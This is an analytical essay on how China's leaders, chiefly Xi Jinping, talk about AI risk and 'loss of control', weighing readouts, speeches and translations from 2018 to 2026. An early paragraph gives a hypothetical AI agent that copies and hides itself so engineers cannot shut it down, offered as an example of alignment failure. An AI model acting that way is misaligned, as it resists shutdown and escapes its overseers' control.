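# How China's leaders see AI risk and loss of control, and whether engineering training shapes their view

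## Who decides AI policy in China, and how can outsiders learn what they think?

The Chinese Communist Party sets China's policy on artificial intelligence, and the Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, is also the country's president. Since at least 2018 Xi has promoted AI as a source of growth and national strength. He has also warned of its dangers. In April 2025 he told the Party's top leaders that AI brings "unprecedented" risks, and in July 2026 he spoke publicly of forestalling "loss of control" (失控). China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, so it matters well beyond China whether Xi really fears AI, and what he fears about it. Many Chinese officials trained as engineers before entering politics, which may affect how they understand the danger.

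AI safety researchers use "loss of control" in a fairly strict sense, to mean that AI systems act outside effective human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to keep the company's servers running. The agent works out that it will fail if the engineers switch it off, so it copies itself onto computers elsewhere and hides the copies. When the engineers cut the power in their own building, the agent keeps working. This is a failure of alignment, the field's word for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The agent ignored the ordinary limits of the job that its developers expected it to respect. It isn't a case of misuse, because nobody directed the agent to do harm. Researchers worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because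 a weak system could hardly manage such an escape. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, notes that AI scientists still disagree about whether powerful systems will ever threaten humanity, and how soon. Chinese officials also apply 失控, the Chinese term for loss of control, to milder failures.

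### Who has a say

China's ministries are under its cabinet, the State Council. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party, which oversees the ministries through its own commissions and keeps Party committees inside them. He wrote this guide after Xi and President Trump met in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue on AI, and he calls parts of it informed speculation.

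Xi is China's top leader. The Politburo, about two dozen people, is the Party's leading body, and its seven-member Standing Committee leads it. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven, has the clearest responsibility for technology. He heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to People's Daily Online's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026), and is also executive vice premier on the State Council, which Premier Li Qiang runs. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission on cyberspace, a post Xi once held. Politburo membership is less stable than its formal structure suggests. In late 2026 the authorities placed Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, under investigation. He had helped nurture the talent behind AI start-ups such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and he was the fourth Politburo member to fall in under two years,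 according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern*.

Leaders at this level give direction and approval but seldom write rules. The State Council issued the two big development plans, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Almost all the regulations have come from the ministries and two agencies of similar standing.

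One of these agencies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. It is both a state regulator and a Party office. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists it under both names among the bodies that jointly issued the policy. For most of the past five years, the CAC focused on the political risks of what AI systems write and recommend. Sheehan finds that over the last two years, the CAC and the organisations under it have also turned to other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control.

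The other agency is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and exposed China's lag behind the United States, top leaders apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, though they never announced it. Sheehan heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group on this but could not confirm it. The visible sign is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023.

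The Ministry of Science and Technology was the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It now advises the leadership on long-term questions and funds large projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates. An official's post therefore gives some clue to which danger they will mention first.

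### What each kind of source reveals

Full texts of Xi's speeches are the best source because they preserve his order, emphasis and qualifications. His staff prepare them, and Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, infers from Xi's taste for obscure classical quotations that he has a large team of ghost writers. Speeches to international conferences are also meant to please foreign listeners, so internal speeches to officials are a better guide to what Xi wants his own side to believe and do.

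Outsiders usually read internal speeches late, when the Party prints them in *Qiushi*, its main theory journal. The Center for China Analysis' *China 5* reported that an early 2026 *Qiushi* article under Xi's name called for a "powerful currency", in words from a 2024 internal speech that nobody outside had seen. Gore describes a longer delay, in which a November 2015 speech on Marxist political economy reached the public in August 2020. The publication date is evidence of when the leadership wanted the words known, but a reader who uses it to date Xi's opinion will get it wrong. Readers also have no original to check for cuts.

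Party decisions rank next. Many people shape them, as the drafting of the current five-year plan shows. In September 2025 the Politburo heard a report on opinions gathered inside and outside the Party, asked for revisions, and agreed to send the draft to a full meeting of the Central Committee in October, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Wording that remains after this process probably has broad support, but it is also likely to be short and general. A decision is therefore better evidence that the leadership takes a subject seriously than of what exactly worries it.

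Readouts, the official summaries of closed meetings, reveal less than either, but they make up much of the record. The most useful ones come from the Politburo's study sessions, at which an invited expert lectures on one subject and Xi then speaks. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, began these sessions in 2002, and Xi has held them roughly every six weeks. Two have covered AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. AI is the only frontier technology to have come up twice, according to *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, an article in 聯合新聞網, from Taiwan's United Daily News group.

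A session lasts about two hours, of which Gore allots 80 minutes to the lecture, 30 to questions and discussion, and ten to the general secretary's closing remarks. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) describes how sessions were prepared under Hu. The Party's Policy Research Office chose the topic, and a ministry assembled a team of researchers, who usually had three months to write the lecture. The Policy Research Office and the Party's General Office then approved the text. Officials sat through two or three full rehearsals and corrected the lecturers' volume, tone and pace. After a session, Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes what Gore calls a "sanitised" release, with the topic, the lecturer and some of the general secretary's remarks. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the April 2025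 readout, contains several paragraphs of Xi's instructions. It describes the other Politburo members only as having listened "studiously" and "engaged in discussion".

According to Lu, General Office staff told Chinese reporters that the sessions did more to get policy carried out than to improve it. Gore is harsher and thinks that under Xi they are turning into "policy signalling or political charade", partly because Xi has replaced many of the scholars who lectured with officials. Professors lectured at both AI sessions, so his criticism may apply less to those two. Even if Gore is right, a readout that mentions a danger is good evidence that Xi wanted officials across the country to hear about it, though poor evidence that the Politburo debated it.

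Ministers' essays and speeches are even weaker evidence of what the top leaders think. No minister would contradict Xi in print, and what a minister adds tends to reflect the ministry's own work. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). An intelligence chief is likely to think of enemies first, so his warning is sound evidence of his ministry's views but weak evidence of whether Xi ranks the dangers the same way.

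Diplomats speak to foreign governments with negotiations in mind. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain, but Sheehan hesitated to treat the signature as proof of concern because Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making. Top leaders' remarks to foreign visitors call for the same caution. In October 2026, Ding Xuexiang discussed AI governance with Tim Cook and other members of a university advisory board. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that he invited support for a new international AI organisation and for "common security", but does not indicate which risks he had in mind.

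Reports of private conversations are the hardest evidence to weigh, because they could reveal more than any published text but outsiders can verify them least. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent is the only source for the claim, and he had reason to present the summit as a success. Chinese accounts can be unreliable in the same way. The Hindustan Times reports that after the two presidents met in September 2026, Beijing announced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible", although the White House had made no such agreement.

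### Why a new phrase matters

Chinese officials repeat a leader's wording, often for years. In April 2025 Xi asked for better laws and regulations, policies, application standards and ethical rules for AI, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The following February Premier Li Qiang named the same four kinds of rule in the same order at a State Council study session he led, according to *【ＡＩ】李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用* (黃, 2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report. In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet made Xi's list an instruction to the whole government when they issued guidelines on advanced industries that again group monitoring, warning and emergency response (The Standard, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*).

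Top leaders also adopt phrases from lower-level bodies. In 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI should always be "under human control". At the time, this was only the committee's position. Two years later, nearly the same words appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles. Sheehan treats this as the moment when the top leadership endorsed the idea.

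A new expression in Xi's texts stands out because so much of their wording is repeated. The people who draft and approve the texts have a large stock of safe wording to reuse, so when they depart from it, they have probably done so on purpose. This is an inference from how the texts are written and approved, and it doesn't show who wanted the change or why. A phrase borrowed from foreign documents to please a foreign audience would look just as new as one prompted by real alarm.

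### One word for safety and security

English readers face a further difficulty because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection against enemies). A translator has to pick one or, as Sheehan does when the context doesn't make the meaning clear, write "safety/security".

The choice of translation can make it look as if policy changed when it didn't. *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), a translation of the first AI study session by Stanford's DigiChina project, has Xi calling for AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable". CSET's translation of the 2025 session has him calling for "safety, reliability, and controllability". Xi very likely used the same stock phrase both times, but someone reading only the English might conclude that his concern had shifted from spies to accidents. Sheehan observed in 2024 that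 senior leaders had used the phrase for years, and that the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control more than the behaviour of the systems themselves.

Context sometimes shows which kind of 安全 a document means. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that produces a blueprint for economic and social policy, adopted a decision with one clause on AI 安全. The official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like binding rules. The clause appears among provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, while another section covers the control of AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, but he could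 not tell which ones. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and only a later article in the *People's Daily* referred to the safety of frontier models.

### Authorised words

The main limit on this evidence is that outsiders see words the Party has authorised and very seldom see its leaders deliberate. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the Standing Committee rarely makes its agendas public, and the Center for China Analysis says the "other matters" at the end of a Politburo readout sometimes conceal the sensitive items. If Politburo members disagree about whether loss of control is an urgent danger or a foreign fad, published documents are unlikely to record the disagreement.

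Officials' fear of Xi makes it harder to learn what they think. The Hindustan Times article, citing unnamed people, says that in early 2024 the head of the securities regulator, Yi Huiman, told Xi plainly that share prices were low because the economy was weak. Yi lost his post soon afterwards. The article also says officials now keep some bad news from Xi and invent good news to please him. None of its examples concerns the dangers of AI, but officials who are afraid to disagree with Xi about the stock market have little reason to be franker about AI. When a minister repeats Xi's warning, outsiders learn that the minister is obedient, but not whether he believes the warning or has even thought about it.

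## What has Xi Jinping said about the dangers of AI?

Since 2018, Xi or a Party body he leads has warned about AI on at least nine occasions, usually in a sentence or two. The warnings referred to unspecified "potential risks" in 2018 and to "loss of control" by 2026. Xi has never described in public how people might lose control of an AI system, or what would happen if they did.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Risk wording | What was new |
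|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Study session on AI | Politburo and officials | "potential risks"; "secure, reliable, and controllable" | A Politburo session on AI, with a line on risk |
| May 2023 | National Security Commission | Security officials | "security governance" of data and AI | AI placed beside political security |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign governments | AI "under human control" | Human control in a text of Xi's |
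| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party and state | "oversight systems to ensure the safety" of AI | An order to build a system |
| April 2025 | Study session on AI | Politburo and officials | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | The adjective; monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| January 2026 (full text June) | Study session on future industries | Politburo and officials | "technology out of control" (技术失控) | Loss of control named, for new technologies in general |
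| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference | Foreign leaders | "forestall loss of control"; "always under human control" | Loss of control applied to AI itself |
| 24 September 2026 | White House | Trump and the American public | "always under human control" | A joint duty of China and the United States |
| 19 November 2026 | Talks in Shenzhen | Trump | AI "safety risks"; "always remains under human control" | A call for the two countries to coordinate on these risks |

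### From "potential risks" to a safety system

Xi's 2018 warning came late in a long set of instructions about industry. He asked officials to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI", to protect the people's interests and national security, and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", in DigiChina's translation of the readout. He also wanted research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems. In the same paragraph he called for deeper use of AI in public security, which in China largely means policing. He listed "autonomous operation" among the new features of AI as a sign of how fast the field was moving, and didn't suggest that it might be dangerous. He seems to have worried more that China would miss a technological revolution.

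On 30 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. The Associated Press, in *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), quoted Xinhua's report that the meeting discussed the need to "safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Political security means above all the security of Party rule, so the commission was probably concerned, at least partly, that AI could weaken that rule. Xinhua's line about preparing for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" referred to national security as a whole, though in an article on AI it can sound like a warning about AI escaping human control.

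On the same day, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement in the United States that called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese wording does not suggest a link between the two events. The Beijing Youth Daily reported a fuller sentence on AI from the meeting, about assessing potential risks and ensuring safety, reliability and control, which nearly repeats the 2018 sentence. Xinhua also attributed the passage on AI to the meeting, not to Xi personally.

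Five months later Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he still describes as his own proposal. Its phrase "under human control" is less ambiguous than "controllable". A chip supply chain is "controllable" if China controls it, and a chatbot is if censors control it, whereas "human control" suggests a contrast between people and machines. But Xi addressed the initiative to foreign governments, and he kept using "controllable" with his own officials.

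The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 is a collective text. Its one clause on AI safety added an instruction to build an oversight system but named no danger.

### "Unprecedented risks and challenges"

The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, a few months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek impressed the industry with its new models. In CSET's translation, Xi's remarks fill six paragraphs. The first four cover AI's strategic importance, the need to "win superiority", China's advantages in data and industry, and support for companies and talent. The fifth, on risk, opens by saying that AI brings both "an unprecedented opportunity for development" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". Quoting only the second phrase makes Xi sound more alarmed than he was. Still, he chose to call the risks "unprecedented", whereas in 2018 he had called them only "potential".

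Xi then asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He didn't explain them, but the terms are familiar from disaster management. For a flood, monitoring means measuring the river, early warning means telling people downstream that the water is rising, and emergency response means evacuating them. For AI, the equivalents might be government tests of new models for dangerous abilities, alerts from developers when a model shows one, and a plan for shutting the model down. Emergency response is the most telling of the three, because officials who plan for it have accepted that prevention may fail.

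Commenting in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote that China's leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. They found that the exact phrase describing the three systems was new, but that similar mechanisms appeared in China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government had revised in February 2025.

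An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, thought Xi's wording was closer to that of documents from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that deals with foreign AI safety institutes. At a summit in Paris that February, the association had circulated a list of priorities that included warning thresholds for AI systems with "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The contributor concluded that the ideas of China's safety-minded AI scientists had resonated with the Party's top leaders.

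The origin of the wording is a clue to what Xi feared. If his drafters borrowed it from emergency planning, he may regard AI as one more hazard to manage, like floods or epidemics. If they borrowed it from AI safety researchers, he may have been thinking of systems that escape control. The readout fits both explanations, but emergency planning is the simpler one, because drafters like to reuse approved wording and the government had just revised its emergency plan.

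The specialists also disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, called the remarks Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Helen Toner, of CSET, was struck by how closely they followed earlier Party messages. She pointed out that the readout contains nothing on large language models, AI agents, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work) or superintelligence. Xi's tone had become graver, but his account of the danger was about as vague as in 2018. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the session had dealt with the risks of frontier AI, but said nobody had confirmed this.

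Xi described the danger of falling behind much more concretely. He told the Politburo to face China's gaps "head-on" and to master high-end chips and basic software. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, took this as a response to what the leadership probably sees as "an existential threat from falling behind on AI development". Xi wanted the resulting hardware and software to be "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning free of dependence on foreigners. Three paragraphs later, he called for the "controllability" of AI as a safety goal. A search of his remarks for the word "control" will therefore turn up his worries about American export restrictions as well as about AI.

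### What Xi told the Politburo in January 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines). The readout was published the next day and translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026). Xi asked officials to balance development and security, to find effective ways of regulating, and to "guard against related risks". That last phrase is the readout's only mention of risk. The translation comes with three takeaways, and the only risk they mention is that companies will lose money.

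*Qiushi* printed the speech itself in June, under a title that the newsletter Sinocism translated as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). The sentence on risk begins and ends as it does in the readout, but 37 characters in the middle replace the six that mean "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). Xi told the Politburo to build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three as in April 2025. He also told it to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), breakdowns of ethics, and the abuse of data.

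For four months, only the readout of Xi's remarks to the Politburo was public, and it mentioned no specific danger. According to the full text, he had named loss of control in those remarks, more than five months before he raised it with foreign leaders.

The absence of the alarming words from the readout is poor evidence that the Party considered loss of control a sensitive topic, because the readout also omits details and unflattering remarks on other subjects. Xi told the Politburo that China's future industries had "no shortage of shortcomings", but the readout mentions only their "positive momentum". It leaves out his warning to local governments against chasing fashions and "burning money". He wanted a society that encourages innovation and "tolerates failure", but the readout includes only the encouragement. These cuts suggest that whoever prepared the readout was shortening a long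 speech, not singling out the alarming words.

The readouts of the 2018 and April 2025 sessions are summaries, and Xi may have been more specific about the dangers of AI at both than outsiders know. Outsiders can therefore conclude little from a readout that doesn't mention a danger.

Two cautions apply to the *Qiushi* text. First, editors had four months and could have added the examples of risk, though Xi was already talking about the three systems by then. Second, Xi was speaking of future industries in general, and people can lose control of an engineered microbe as well as a robot. He may have had AI mainly in mind, since he had first asked for the three systems in his remarks on AI, but he didn't single it out.

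Even so, the passage is important because Xi had no foreign audience to please at a Politburo study session. Unless the words were added later, he thought the danger was worth raising with his own colleagues.

### "Forestall loss of control"

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, before an audience that included several foreign presidents and prime ministers and the secretary-general of the United Nations. Near the beginning of his speech he put four questions to humanity. The first, in the official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony of 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), was "How to get along with thinking machines?" Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), is closer to the Chinese: "when machines begin to think, how are humans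 to get along with them?" Xi left the question open, but it is more unusual for him than anything in the readouts of 2018 or 2025.

The second of the four points he then made was about risk. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and countries should take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks", which are roughly those that arise inside AI systems and those that follow from their use. He repeated his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time adding that they should strengthen security, "prevent abuses and malicious use", and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Because he listed misuse separately, human control probably means more than stopping criminals and terrorists, and most likely refers to controlling the behaviour of the AI itself. However, official Chinese lists often contain overlapping items, so this inference is tentative.

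Xi ended the same point by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He was almost certainly thinking of American restrictions on technology exports to China.

Xi mentioned "loss of control" in the closing passage. He said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", that oversight must be "precise and effective", and that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This is the plainest warning he has given about AI. In January he had spoken of technology in general. But he used the phrase only once, and did not say what it covers or which measures he meant.

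About 200 of the roughly 1,300 words in the official English text, or 15 per cent, are about risk, even counting the complaint about national security. Xi spent most of the speech on growth, open-source technology, respect for different civilisations, the role of the United Nations, and help for developing countries. He celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which he presented as China's answer to those countries' needs. He made specific promises of help, but none comparable on loss of control. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, set up AI centres with six regional groups, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system.

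So the speech was mainly a bid to lead the developing world in AI, but that bid didn't need warnings that AI might escape control. Such warnings are unlikely to win over governments that want access to AI, and Xi could have stopped at misuse and inequality, which are easier subjects. He or his drafters chose to go further, which is some evidence of real concern, though it doesn't show how strong the concern is.

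The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), keeps "always under human control" but omits the sentence on forestalling loss of control. Xinhua published the complete speech the same day, so the ministry wasn't trying to hide that sentence. This makes it more likely that the cuts to the January speech were also ordinary editing.

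### Human control, in Washington and Shenzhen

Two months later Xi repeated the phrase "under human control" in Washington, where he met Trump on 24 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, he put AI first among the subjects for discussion. He said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", and to ensure that its development is "always under human control". In Shanghai he had addressed all countries, but at the White House he gave this duty to China and the United States. His remarks gave a different impression from Trump's social media post before the meeting, which said that Trump wanted to leave superintelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. An American official told the newspaper that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern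 in China over whether either government could contain the technology. The official may have had good information, but this is an American account of Chinese views.

Xi spoke about AI again in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen. On 18 November he praised the region's large AI models and called for deeper cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders. The passage on innovation in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), where he made these remarks, contains no warning about AI. The next day he told heads of government that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and that they should "encourage the broad application of AI". The full text, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2026), contains nothing about the risks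 of AI.

Xi repeated the warning when he met Trump that same day. He said China and the United States should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua's account.

On the same day, Xi described AI as an engine of growth to one audience and as a danger to another. The agenda partly explains the difference, since APEC is an economic forum, but the difference also suggests that risk isn't on his mind every time he talks about AI. He raises it when the subject is governance or security, and he has now raised it twice with Trump. Perhaps he thinks only the two leading AI powers can do much about it. Or perhaps he sees it as a useful area for cooperation with a president whose government is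 tightening controls on chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Xi's words fit either motive, and he could easily have both.

American accounts of the Shenzhen talks add little that is reliable. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated for safety, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report. Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. He also told NBC that during his visit to China the two had agreed on the value of at least minimal guardrails. HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters, reported that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

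Bessent's claim about military decisions is more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's sentence on human control, given in the same article, doesn't mention the military, so Bessent's claim doesn't belong among Xi's known statements.

In these texts, Xi uses the phrase "under human control" only when addressing foreigners. With his own officials he has preferred "controllable" and, in January 2026, "technology out of control". The sample is small, but it suggests that "under human control" is diplomatic wording. Chinese diplomacy usually keeps its wording consistent, so Xi's use of the phrase in July, September and November doesn't show that he was becoming more alarmed.

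### What Xi hasn't said

Xi doesn't mention superintelligence or AGI in any of these speeches or readouts. After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, Chinese state media still reported Xi as talking about artificial intelligence. He has come closest to discussing superintelligence in his question about machines that begin to think, though a machine could think without being more intelligent than people.

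He also has not said that AI could cause human extinction or any other specific catastrophe. His phrase "unprecedented risks" could include such a catastrophe, but it could equally mean unemployment, cyberattacks and political unrest on a new scale.

He also hasn't proposed any limits on training powerful models, such as a pause, a ceiling on computing power or a ban on any type of system. In Shanghai he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and all the measures he has asked for are meant to work while development continues. Johanna Costigan, of the Paulson Institute, argued in DigiChina's collection that Chinese policymakers would tolerate even AGI if it were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Xi's words since then are consistent with her view. He did urge restraint on the developers of new technology in January 2026, because he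 thought local governments were wasting money.

An omission from a readout is weak evidence of Xi's views, because a readout may leave out some of what he said. The Shanghai speech is better evidence, because its full text is public and he could have mentioned superintelligence or limits on training. He may still have believed more than he chose to say. One possible reason is that China is behind the United States in frontier AI, and a limit on training that bound both countries could keep it there.

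## What have other senior Chinese officials said?

Officials below Xi can choose which dangers of AI to stress, and most have stressed dangers other than loss of control, such as rivalry between countries, unequal access to technology, hostile foreigners or falling behind. The clearest exceptions are an ambassador who told the United Nations in 2023 that people must be able to stop AI, and a middle-ranking CAC official who spoke of "extreme loss of control" in September 2026.

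| Main danger | Speaker and office | Date and audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines beyond human control | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | July 2023, Security Council | People must be able to "press the stop button" |
| Machines beyond human control, among others | Wang Lihong, deputy bureau head, CAC | September 2026, Chinese reporters | A risk of "extreme loss of control" is emerging |
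| Unrestrained competition | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | January 2025, Davos | "Disorderly competition" would become a "gray rhino" |
| Unrestrained competition | Sun Lei, deputy ambassador to the UN | September 2026, other governments | Military AI could lead to miscalculation and an arms race |
| Exclusion from technology | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN | December 2024, Security Council | AI isn't a pie for a small group to divide |
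| Exclusion from technology | Li Qiang, premier | July 2025, World AI Conference | AI could become "the preserve of a few countries" |
| Foreign AI used against China; domestic disorder | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | September 2026, readers of the CAC's journal | Hostile forces use AI against China's political security |
| Falling behind | Yin Hejun, science minister; Li Lecheng, industry minister | June 2026, Party readers | China must win the lead in future industries |
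| None named | Sun Xiaobo, foreign ministry official for AI | August 2026, UN meeting | China is speeding up research on a broader AI law |

### Zhang Jun's stop button

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, said governments should keep the technology from "turning into a runaway wild horse". He asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and testing of AI systems throughout their life cycle. He also said governments should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

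The runaway horse is weak evidence of Zhang's view, because it is a stock Chinese image for anything that has got out of hand. The stop button is stronger evidence, because people need one only for a machine that might keep going when they want it to stop. Zhang mentioned the button in a sentence about testing AI in general, though he may have been thinking of weapons, since the Security Council deals with war and he also said that "autonomous machine killing" must not occur.

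Zhang spoke three months before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and almost two years before Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so Chinese diplomats were already using very similar language in 2023. This makes it a little more likely that Xi's drafters put his list together from phrases already in official use rather than in response to a new fear in 2025.

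South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* reports that in the same speech Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of trying to create "exclusive clubs" and barriers to others' technological development. He also opposed using AI to seek "military hegemony". Two other accounts of the speech are each one-sided. MIRI's memo includes his warnings but leaves out the accusations. *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the stop button but cuts the words about risks beyond human control from the sentence before it.

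Zhang sounded different on a panel with other senior Chinese diplomats about what China should do. Zhao, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, writes that Zhang called for more "forward-looking" research because AI had become a focus of competition between the great powers, and for regulation because it "still has a lot of uncertainty". He cited the United States as a cautionary example because companies there, rather than the government, control much of the technology. His concern on the panel was who controls AI developers, which is a separate issue from whether people can control AI itself.

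Fu Cong, who like Zhang served as China's ambassador, addressed the Council when it took up AI again in December 2024. His main concern in China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) is exclusion, a different danger from the one Zhang emphasized. He said that a few countries should not decide the rules for everyone and that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences".

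### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. His prepared speech, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025), treated AI as an opportunity and raised only one problem with it, the widening gap between rich and poor countries. He gave his warnings about AI afterwards, when Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, asked him questions. Ding had probably prepared for a question on AI, since the meeting's theme was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age".

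The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), the official summary of his answer, confirms a remark that foreign commentators often repeat. Ding compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver doesn't feel safe pressing the gas pedal unless he is sure the brake works. In this comparison, good brakes let a driver go faster, so Ding wasn't calling for a slowdown. He went on to say that China already had "robust regulatory systems" and was confident of managing AI well.

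Ding's actual warning was about rivalry. He said that if countries fell into "disorderly competition", AI governance would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's memo quotes him as saying "reckless competition", which suggests a disregard for safety that "disorderly" doesn't. The memo cites a video of the event, so "reckless" is probably an interpreter's choice. Ding also hoped that good rules would make AI "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's box". China Daily (2025) expanded this into a Pandora's box "of uncontrollable risks". The official summary mentions Pandora's box without the word "uncontrollable", so China Daily's version is poor evidence that Ding was talking about loss of control.

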